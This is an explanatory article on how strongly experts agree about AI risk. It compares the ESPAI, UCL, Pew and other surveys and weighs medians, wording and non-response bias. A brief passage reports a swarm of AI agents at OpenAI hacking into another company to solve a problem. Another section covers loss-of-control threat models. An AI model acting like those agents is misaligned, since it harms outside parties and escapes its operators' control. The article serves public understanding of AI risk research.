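# Expert Consensus on AI Risk: How Strong It Is, How It Is Measured, and the Case Against Overstatement

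## What does it mean to say that experts agree about AI risk?

Expert opinion on AI risk is the range of views that AI researchers, forecasters and safety specialists hold about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to do serious harm, whether through misuse, accident, effects on society or a loss of human control. Researchers have tried to measure these views since at least 2016, when the research group AI Impacts first ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire for researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. The group repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and others have organized forecasting panels and published open letters and official reports.

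Much of this work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. A person's own probability for such an outcome is informally called p(doom). A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, and each study sets its own threshold for "very large". The subject reached a wide audience in September 2026, when safety researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

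People who want strict regulation of AI and people who regard talk of extinction as fantasy both cite experts who support them. The sentence "experts agree about AI risk" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies what they agree on and what form their agreement takes.

### Six claims

The sentence can stand for at least six claims, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. AI already does harm.
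2. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe.
3. Humans could lose control of AI systems.
4. The probability of losing control is high enough for the risk to deserve priority.
5. AI will probably cause human extinction.
6. Governments or companies must adopt a particular policy, such as a halt to the most advanced AI development.

Agreement on one claim does not carry over to the next, because each step adds something that a reasonable person can deny.

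Hardly anyone disputes that AI already does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, although there is still little systematic data on how common these uses are.

The claim about misuse is partly a forecast. Criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk. The panellists who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21 per cent probability of a catastrophic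 outcome by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in financial loss. A very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would therefore count, though most people picture something quite different when they hear the word.

Someone can take all of that seriously and still doubt that AI systems will escape human control. Misuse requires only a person with bad intentions and a capable tool. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control: the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be disposed to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, many researchers fear people, nations or groups turning AI on their adversaries much more than AI agents deciding on their own to end humanity.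 One of the sceptics in that article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi".

Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly", which they attribute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Experts agree more about present systems. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities such a scenario requires, and in September Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still reported general agreement that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. In between, as the L.A. Times recounted, a swarm of 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. That was a failure of control, but not a loss of control in Bengio and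 colleagues' sense, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

Judging whether a risk deserves priority means weighing its probability against the stakes. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected 83 million deaths. Someone who reasons this way can rank AI among the world's most urgent problems while thinking that humanity will almost certainly survive it. Others distrust any calculation that multiplies an enormous harm by a probability nobody can check. Two experts may therefore agree on the probability of extinction but disagree about how much priority the risk deserves.

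Far fewer experts say that extinction is likely. One who does is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of this outcome. He told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that the death of everyone on the planet is "the most likely outcome". The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's summary of the poll, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60 and 80 per cent. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. An estimate of 10 per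 cent fits neither group. Newspapers often treat it as a prediction of doom, although anyone who gives it thinks that humanity is nine times as likely to escape as not.

Claims about policy differ from forecasts because a probability alone cannot settle what anyone ought to do. Saeri and colleagues draw this distinction in their own results. They treat disagreement about which groups are exposed to a risk as factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it, and disagreement about who should bear responsibility as largely a matter of values. They did not ask the panel which countermeasures to adopt. Two commenters on an article by the commentator Richard Hanania identify further gaps between forecasts and policy. One argues that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same response, so people who disagree widely about the probability may want the same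 law. Another points out that some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to regulate AI in time. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those numbers as a reason not to regulate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That majority is well short of a consensus, and it combines support for two different policies.

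### Four forms of agreement

In the simplest sense, experts agree when nearly all of them give the same answer, or a close one, to the same question. This needs a threshold, and Saeri and colleagues set a strict one for their questions about vulnerability and responsibility, which panellists answered on a five-point scale. They counted a result as consensus only if at least 90 per cent of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. By that standard the panel agreed, for instance, that the users of AI systems are extremely vulnerable to the concentration of power. It agreed far less often about intermediate cases. When the researchers asked each panellist to name the three risks that worried them most, the answers showed "dispersion rather than consensus", and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent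 of the lists.

Most headlines about expert opinion rest on something weaker than agreement, the median of a set of scattered answers. Suppose that five researchers put the probability of extinction at 0, 1, 10, 25 and 90 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 10 per cent, and the mean is 25.2 per cent. A journalist could truthfully report either figure, but answers that span 90 percentage points are not a consensus. If the highest answer were 30 instead of 90, the mean would fall to 13.2 and the median would stay at 10. Five researchers who agreed much more closely, answering 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 per cent, would also have a median of 10.

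Real answers look much more like the scattered five. In the ESPAI of 2024, the quartiles (the points that cut the ordered answers into four equal groups) were 1, 10 and 25 per cent. Hanania concluded from this that the field "can't agree on anything". That goes too far, since people who differ over extinction may well agree about fraud or cyberattacks, but he has a point on this one question. For the survey of 2023, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the spread of answers from the 1,321 researchers who were asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment and responded. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents predicted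 a probability of 5 per cent or more, but the same median also means that half predicted 5 per cent or less.

Kauk then put the same question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among humans. He does not regard these as independent judgments, since the models probably repeat their training data, including published expert polls. He worries that people who consult such systems will see a consensus that does not exist among humans.

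A median also means little unless everyone has answered the same question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three researchers' personal estimates of extinction risk that can't be meaningfully averaged: more than 10 per cent within ten years, about 50 per cent with no time limit, and 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

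People who sign a joint statement agree to its wording. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signatories call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It gives no probability and proposes no policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can honestly sign it, and so can someone who puts it at 90 per cent. A signature is therefore evidence only that the signatory supports the claim about priority. The list of signatures also does not show what share of the field agrees, since people who did not sign may have objected, hesitated or never heard of the statement.

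In an official assessment, a group of appointed experts reviews the research and agrees on a common text. More than 100 experts contributed to the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Such a group agrees on a description of the evidence, which may include disagreement among experts, as it does for loss of control. The assessment states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or of the governments behind it. It also makes no specific policy recommendations, so a politician who cites it as proof that a hundred experts back a particular law has misread it.

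### Overselling and dooming

Misreadings of that sort are one source of overstatement. People oversell both AI's abilities and its dangers when they claim more than the evidence supports. A company oversells its system's abilities if it presents a high score on a professional exam as proof that the system can do the profession's work, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. A campaigner would have oversold the dangers by telling an audience in early 2026 that the chatbots on their phones could already escape human control permanently.

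Dooming is announcing a bad ending with more confidence than the evidence supports. The ending may be humanity's, as when somebody declares it certain that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all, or the AI field's, as when somebody declares after one disappointing product that the technology has failed and the money will soon be gone. QUT's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* lists among current claims both that the AI bubble is about to burst and that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Dooming about the field can also be called writing off. That term covers a second conclusion people draw from the same disappointments, that concern about AI is finished too.

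Whether any of these names fits a statement depends on the evidence behind it, not on how frightening it sounds. Soares thinks his arguments justify his confidence, and if they do, he is not dooming.

### Why the field is hard to poll

We can't judge whether a claim of consensus is overstated without knowing what experts think, and that is hard to find out for several reasons. One is that the field is young. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the possibility decades ago that machines might escape human control, but few people have studied the question for long. Saeri and colleagues counted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions as an expert.

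People also dispute who belongs to the field. Those who build AI systems and those who study their dangers overlap only in part. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers have encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety, and that the respondents who knew least about those ideas worried least. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their own panel may be skewed in a similar way, because specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more concerned than colleagues who ignore the invitation. Poll results therefore depend heavily on who is invited and who replies.

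Experts are also estimating the chance of events that have never happened. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel could anchor its estimates for cybercrime to past cases, and that experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to found modern AI, called a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview that International Business Times quotes in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Some of the Nordic experts in the Swedish poll answered that too little is known for any estimate. A survey that accepts only a number has to either leave such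 people out or record a figure that they do not believe in.

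## What do the largest surveys of AI researchers find?

The ESPAI is the longest-running attempt to get such numbers from AI researchers. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, analysed answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Each round draws a new sample, but the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the two earlier rounds. A shift in the answers therefore probably reflects a change in opinion, or in who replied, more than a change in wording.

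In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers, in an open question, what one thing about AI worried them most. Only about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk. This seems to clash with the ESPAI, in which the median researcher puts a 10 per cent chance on human extinction or something comparable.

### The chance of extinction

In December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR). It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers to date, although AI Impacts'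 own 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

The detailed figures for 2024 come from press accounts, the fullest of which is by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and, after rounding, the same mean.

In the best-known question of the ESPAI, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and it sets no deadline. The L.A. Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is a far stronger claim than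 an answer of 10 per cent to the ESPAI question.

For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event began, when asked an adapted version of the question. The exact gap between their estimate and the researchers' deserves little weight, because the audience had chosen to attend and their version added the condition that AI development goes on unimpeded. But AI researchers as a group are clearly less alarmed than the people who come to hear about the subject.

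AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question. Portfolio reports that, among the 1,489 people who answered one of them, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. So at most 26 per cent can believe that AI will probably cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is strong evidence against any claim that AI researchers expect that outcome. The results also do not support calling the danger negligible, because half of the respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.

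The median on the general question doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent little more than a year later. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so concern did not double. A median can jump when very few people change their minds, especially if most respondents answer in round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 5 per cent and the other 49 answer 10, the median is 5. If two people then move from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10, while the mean rises only from 7.45 to 7.55.

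Something similar may have happened between the two rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one of the four wordings used in 2023 already had a median of 10 per cent. The share of respondents at or above 10 per cent in 2024 therefore matches the top of the 2023 range. Researchers probably became more worried, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

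The fourth wording dates from 2016 and concerns the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median probabilities that respondents gave to five outcomes in 2016: 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome, 25 for a good one, 20 for a neutral one, 10 for a bad one and 5 for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. That 5 per cent does not form a single series with the 5 and 10 per cent of the later rounds, because the 2016 respondents were judging the effects of HLMI and not of AI advances in general.

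Answers to this question also show that many respondents saw a chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. A newspaper could report the same answers as "most AI researchers are optimistic" or "optimists admit AI could kill us" without saying anything false.

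### When HLMI might arrive

AI Impacts also asks when HLMI will arrive, and combines the answers into a forecast of the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent. That year was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2060 for the 2022 round, a negligible difference.) Between the first and last rounds, the forecast moved 19 years earlier and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Twelve of the 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

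These dates are midpoints of very wide forecasts. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, assuming science continues undisrupted. The midpoint also depends heavily on the question. In 2024, respondents asked when machines could automate every occupation gave a combined estimate of 2098. That is 56 years later than the date for HLMI, though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply would seem to cover every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large. The forecast for occupations has also been moving closer. It was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

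The expected date of HLMI matters because it affects how much time people have to solve whatever safety problems there are. But an early date does not by itself support any of the six claims about risk, because a researcher may expect HLMI by 2042 and think it will be safe. Expecting it as late as 2090 is also compatible with thinking it will be fatal.

### What ESPAI respondents worry about and what they want

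Besides asking about extinction, AI Impacts asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83 per cent of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, for instance through deepfakes, warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 per cent thought the same of dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality. The share was 46 per cent for powerful AI systems with badly set goals and 43 per cent for AI that causes a catastrophe.

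Many more researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about AI acting against human wishes. Still, AI Impacts points out that in 2023 at least a third of respondents considered each of the eleven listed scenarios worthy of substantial or extreme concern. Respondents could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked, so these percentages are weak evidence of which dangers researchers would put first.

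In 2024, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research, up from 47 per cent in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68 per cent in a separate survey of machine-learning researchers. The rise from 2016 to 2024 is more impressive than it looks, because the questions ask about priority relative to the present, and researchers satisfied with the field's growth since 2016 would no longer have asked for more. However, the 2021 paper's definition of AI safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, so researchers could agree because they wanted more reliable software, even if they never thought about extinction.

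The researchers surveyed supported more safety research, but in late 2024 they had no consensus for or against slowing AI development, and none for halting it. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development over the following five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the current one, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent chose a slower one. The share that wanted a much slower pace rose notably, from 5 to 9 per cent, but remained a small minority.

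### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to polling scientists this way. They argue that the ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides the variety and uncertainty of their opinions. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey. Their objection has some force when only the median is reported, but less when the full spread of answers is included, because the spread shows a good deal of disagreement.

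The UCL team emailed 99,516 researchers who had posted AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024 to arXiv, a website for scientific papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. They surveyed a broader group than AI Impacts did, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI, as well as people who develop the technology. About 77 per cent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States.

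These researchers were positive about AI on balance. Eighty-seven per cent thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9 per cent thought that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. However, the 87 per cent would include researchers who consider both the benefits and the risks enormous, as well as those who see hardly any risk.

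The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team read the answers and sorted each into up to three of 51 categories. The most common worry was malicious use of AI, which only 10.6 per cent of people mentioned, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk was mentioned by 3.4 per cent, roughly 125 people, and another 1.4 per cent wrote that nothing worried them.

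More researchers named hype, or exaggerated claims about AI, as their top worry (5.1 per cent) than named human extinction. Some meant exaggerated fears as well as exaggerated promise, and one complained that people "overhype it or else see it as an evil in and of itself". The comparison with extinction depends on how the answers were categorised, though, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted several closely related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Their example of a disempowerment answer describes humans gradually losing out as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what the ESPAI asks about.

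The five categories add up to 12 per cent, but one answer could fall into as many as three of them, so the share of researchers with a worry of this sort is somewhere between 4 and 12 per cent. Whether hype worries more people than dangerous advanced AI therefore depends on which categories are counted as the latter. Even if all five are counted, at least 88 per cent of respondents worry most about something else.

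The team did not define AGI, but 51 per cent of respondents agreed that it is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who considered it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. It was also named by 7 per cent of people in companies and 4 per cent of people in universities, so concern about hype is not limited to those outside the industry.

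O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that researchers mostly worry about how people use AI. But half of the same respondents consider AGI inevitable, which is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that they see AI as a normal technology.

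### How 10 per cent and 3 per cent can both be true

AI Impacts asked for a probability and UCL asked for a single top worry, and almost any answer to one question is compatible with almost any answer to the other. Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but worry more about fraud, because fraud is already happening. AI Impacts would report a median of 10 per cent, and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk. If another hundred put the chance at 1 per cent but worried about extinction more than anything else, AI Impacts would report a median of 1 per cent, and UCL would report that all of them named existential risk.

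The ESPAI contains the best evidence that real researchers resemble the first group more than the second. The same respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10 per cent expressed concern about false information almost twice as often as about powerful AI with badly set goals. Their concerns follow much the same order as those in the UCL survey. If UCL had asked them its open question, it would probably have received a low figure for existential risk too.

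Some of the gap may also arise because one survey sampled researchers who had published at a handful of top conferences, while the other sampled from everyone who had posted an AI paper. But if both samples represented the same researchers, 51 per cent of them would put the chance of AI ending or permanently crippling human civilisation at 10 per cent or more, while no more than 12 per cent would name anything related as their greatest worry. At least 39 per cent would therefore see that much risk and still worry more about something else.

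Some researchers may not really mean the probabilities they write down. A person with no settled view may well type 10 when the survey accepts only a number. But people also worry more about risks that are close and that they can do something about, and the ESPAI question has no time limit. A researcher who thinks of extinction as a possibility for the next century can reasonably worry more today about election deepfakes. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation accounts for more of the answers, because neither team asked the same people both questions.

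Researchers can worry about existential risk even if it is not their greatest worry, so the UCL figure does not show that they dismiss it. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, nonetheless answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Similarly, the ESPAI median does not show that extinction is what researchers care about most.

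### Three other surveys

Three further surveys, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarise, did not ask for a probability of extinction but help to fill in the picture.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. In it, 76 per cent said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only current approaches, so these respondents may still think AGI is possible by other means. On priorities, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. "Risks" here can mean anything from biased software to catastrophe.

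Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about AI's effects on society and used a statistical method to group them by their patterns of answers. The largest group, with 40.9 per cent of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 per cent were positive, 9.5 per cent were sceptical, 0.2 per cent were indifferent and 28.8 per cent fell into a group labelled ambiguous. Among the general public, 21.2 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, and 25.3 per cent were sceptical. AI Impacts found the same mixture of hope and fear among researchers in 2023, using a separate sample and different questions, which makes this one of the better-supported findings about the field.

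The Pew Research Center (2025) compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of American adults. Both groups wanted more regulation, so an expert who expects AI to do good overall may still want the government to restrain it.

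### Before and after the summer of 2026

Both the latest ESPAI and the larger UCL survey collected responses in 2024, before the events that made AI risk front-page news in 2026. In July of that year, the swarm of OpenAI agents attacked another company, which SMARTmania identifies as Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Researchers may have become more worried since 2024, or may have concluded that the dangers are manageable, but we can't tell which from the 2024 surveys.

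The only later figures come from a small poll. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. When asked about the risk from self-improving AI, 30.4 per cent said it was very plausible that such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 per cent said it was somewhat plausible and 7.8 per cent said it was not plausible at all. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad.

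About a quarter of respondents (26.2 per cent) thought that AI capable of such self-improvement already exists. In the 2016 ESPAI, half of respondents thought it unlikely that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid spiral of AI systems building better AI systems, was broadly correct. Opinion may have changed a great deal in ten years, but the newer poll's sample of 103 people is too small, and the two questions are too different, to show that it has. Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority favoured slowing or stopping development, but that result may come from the same 103-person poll and so may not be independent confirmation.

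Of the six claims that "experts agree about AI risk" can stand for, each survey bears on only some:

| Survey | Who answered | When | What the researchers asked | Result | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 authors at leading AI venues | 2016 | Long-run effect of HLMI; date of HLMI | Median 5% for an extremely bad outcome; 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 | Whether the risk deserves priority; whether extinction is likely |
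| ESPAI 2022 | 738 authors | 2022 | Long-run effect of HLMI; chance of extinction or similar disempowerment; date of HLMI | Median 5% for an extremely bad outcome; 50% chance of HLMI by 2059 | Whether the risk deserves priority; whether extinction is likely |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 authors | October 2023 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment; date of HLMI | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | Whether the risk deserves priority; whether extinction is likely |
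| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 authors | December 2024 | The same, with scenarios and preferred pace | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; 50% chance of HLMI by 2042; 34% want a slower pace and 34% a faster one | Misuse; loss of control; whether the risk deserves priority; whether extinction is likely; policy |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June to July 2024 | Greatest single worry; balance of risks and benefits | 3.4% existential risk, 5.1% hype; 87% say benefits outweigh or balance risks | Existing harm; misuse; loss of control (as worries, not probabilities) |
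| AAAI | 475 respondents | Published 2025 | Whether scaling leads to AGI; research priorities | 76% think it unlikely; 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first | Policy, and only for research |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | 2,352 AI scientists | Published 2025 | Perceived risks and benefits for society | 40.9% see high risks and high benefits | Existing harm, loosely |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts | Published 2025 | Effect on the United States over twenty years; regulation | 56% expect a positive effect; experts and public both want more regulation | Policy |
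| Cybernews | 103 authors of AI papers | October 2026 | Risk from self-improving AI; pace | 30.4% find a major risk within five years very plausible; almost 40% want to slow down | Whether the risk deserves priority; policy |

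## How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

In late 2024 AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 90 per cent of them did not reply. Critics also object to how the questions were worded and who was invited. Some of these objections seriously weaken particular figures, but AI Impacts has good answers to others.

### The people who did not reply

When people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not, even a very large sample gives a misleading result. Statisticians call this non-response bias, and some simple arithmetic shows how much room there is for it here. Among the 2024 respondents, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51 per cent gave extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of at least 10 per cent. If q is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone invited is

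0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × q.

The true share could be anywhere from 5.1 per cent, if no non-respondents hold the view, to 95.1 per cent, if all of them do. Without some assumption about non-respondents, we therefore learn almost nothing about the field as a whole.

Neither extreme is believable, though. For the true share to be 5.1 per cent, every researcher on the list who held this view would have to have replied. A more reasonable worry is that q is about 30 per cent, which would make the true share about 32 per cent. About 16 per cent of the researchers who hold the view would then have replied, compared with about 7 per cent of the others. Non-response could therefore make a view held by about a third of the field appear to be held by half, but only if researchers who hold it were more than twice as likely to reply.

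Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that large-scale bias is implausible, drawing mostly on evidence from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have known that they would be asked about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so very few can have left in protest over those questions. Respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey to raise the alarm, yet they gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent.

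AI Impacts also checked whether some groups had responded more often than others. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia also responded less often but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would make the field look less worried than it is.

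All this is good evidence against the suspicion that AI safety enthusiasts flooded the survey. It is weaker evidence about researchers who stay away because they think such surveys are pointless or harmful. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other things, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve answers are too few to show how common that attitude is among the many thousands who never replied. The response rate also fell from 15 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, while the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, so part of the rise may come from a change in who answered.

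### Comparing response rates

Low response rates are normal for surveys of this kind. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 per cent.

O’Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent for the UCL survey, which looks close to the ESPAI's 10 per cent. But 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 of 99,516 people). Of these, 5,318 finished, and 4,260 ended up in the analysis, which is 4.3 per cent of those invited. Grace sets a UCL rate of 4 per cent against 15 per cent for her own 2023 survey, but her figure counts everyone who answered anything at all. A fair comparison uses the same stage for each survey:

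| Survey | People invited | Started or answered something | Included in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | About 14% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| UCL 2024 | 99,516 | 7.6% | 4.3% |

The 8.0 per cent is slightly too low. AI Impacts removed respondents it had invited by mistake, but the total must still include some people who were invited by mistake and never replied.

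The ESPAI did better at both stages. AI Impacts paid its respondents, while the UCL team offered no incentive, and about 30 per cent of those who started the UCL survey did not finish it. The bounds calculation leaves the UCL result just as uncertain. With no assumption about the people who did not answer, the share of researchers who worry most about existential risk could be anything from about 0.1 to about 96 per cent. So nobody can consistently dismiss the ESPAI because of non-response and cite UCL's 3 per cent as what AI researchers think.

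### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined a 2023 invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought people could use almost any answers to those questions to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they give a number, and AI Impacts does not ask them to justify it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions raised human extinction without specifying how it could happen.

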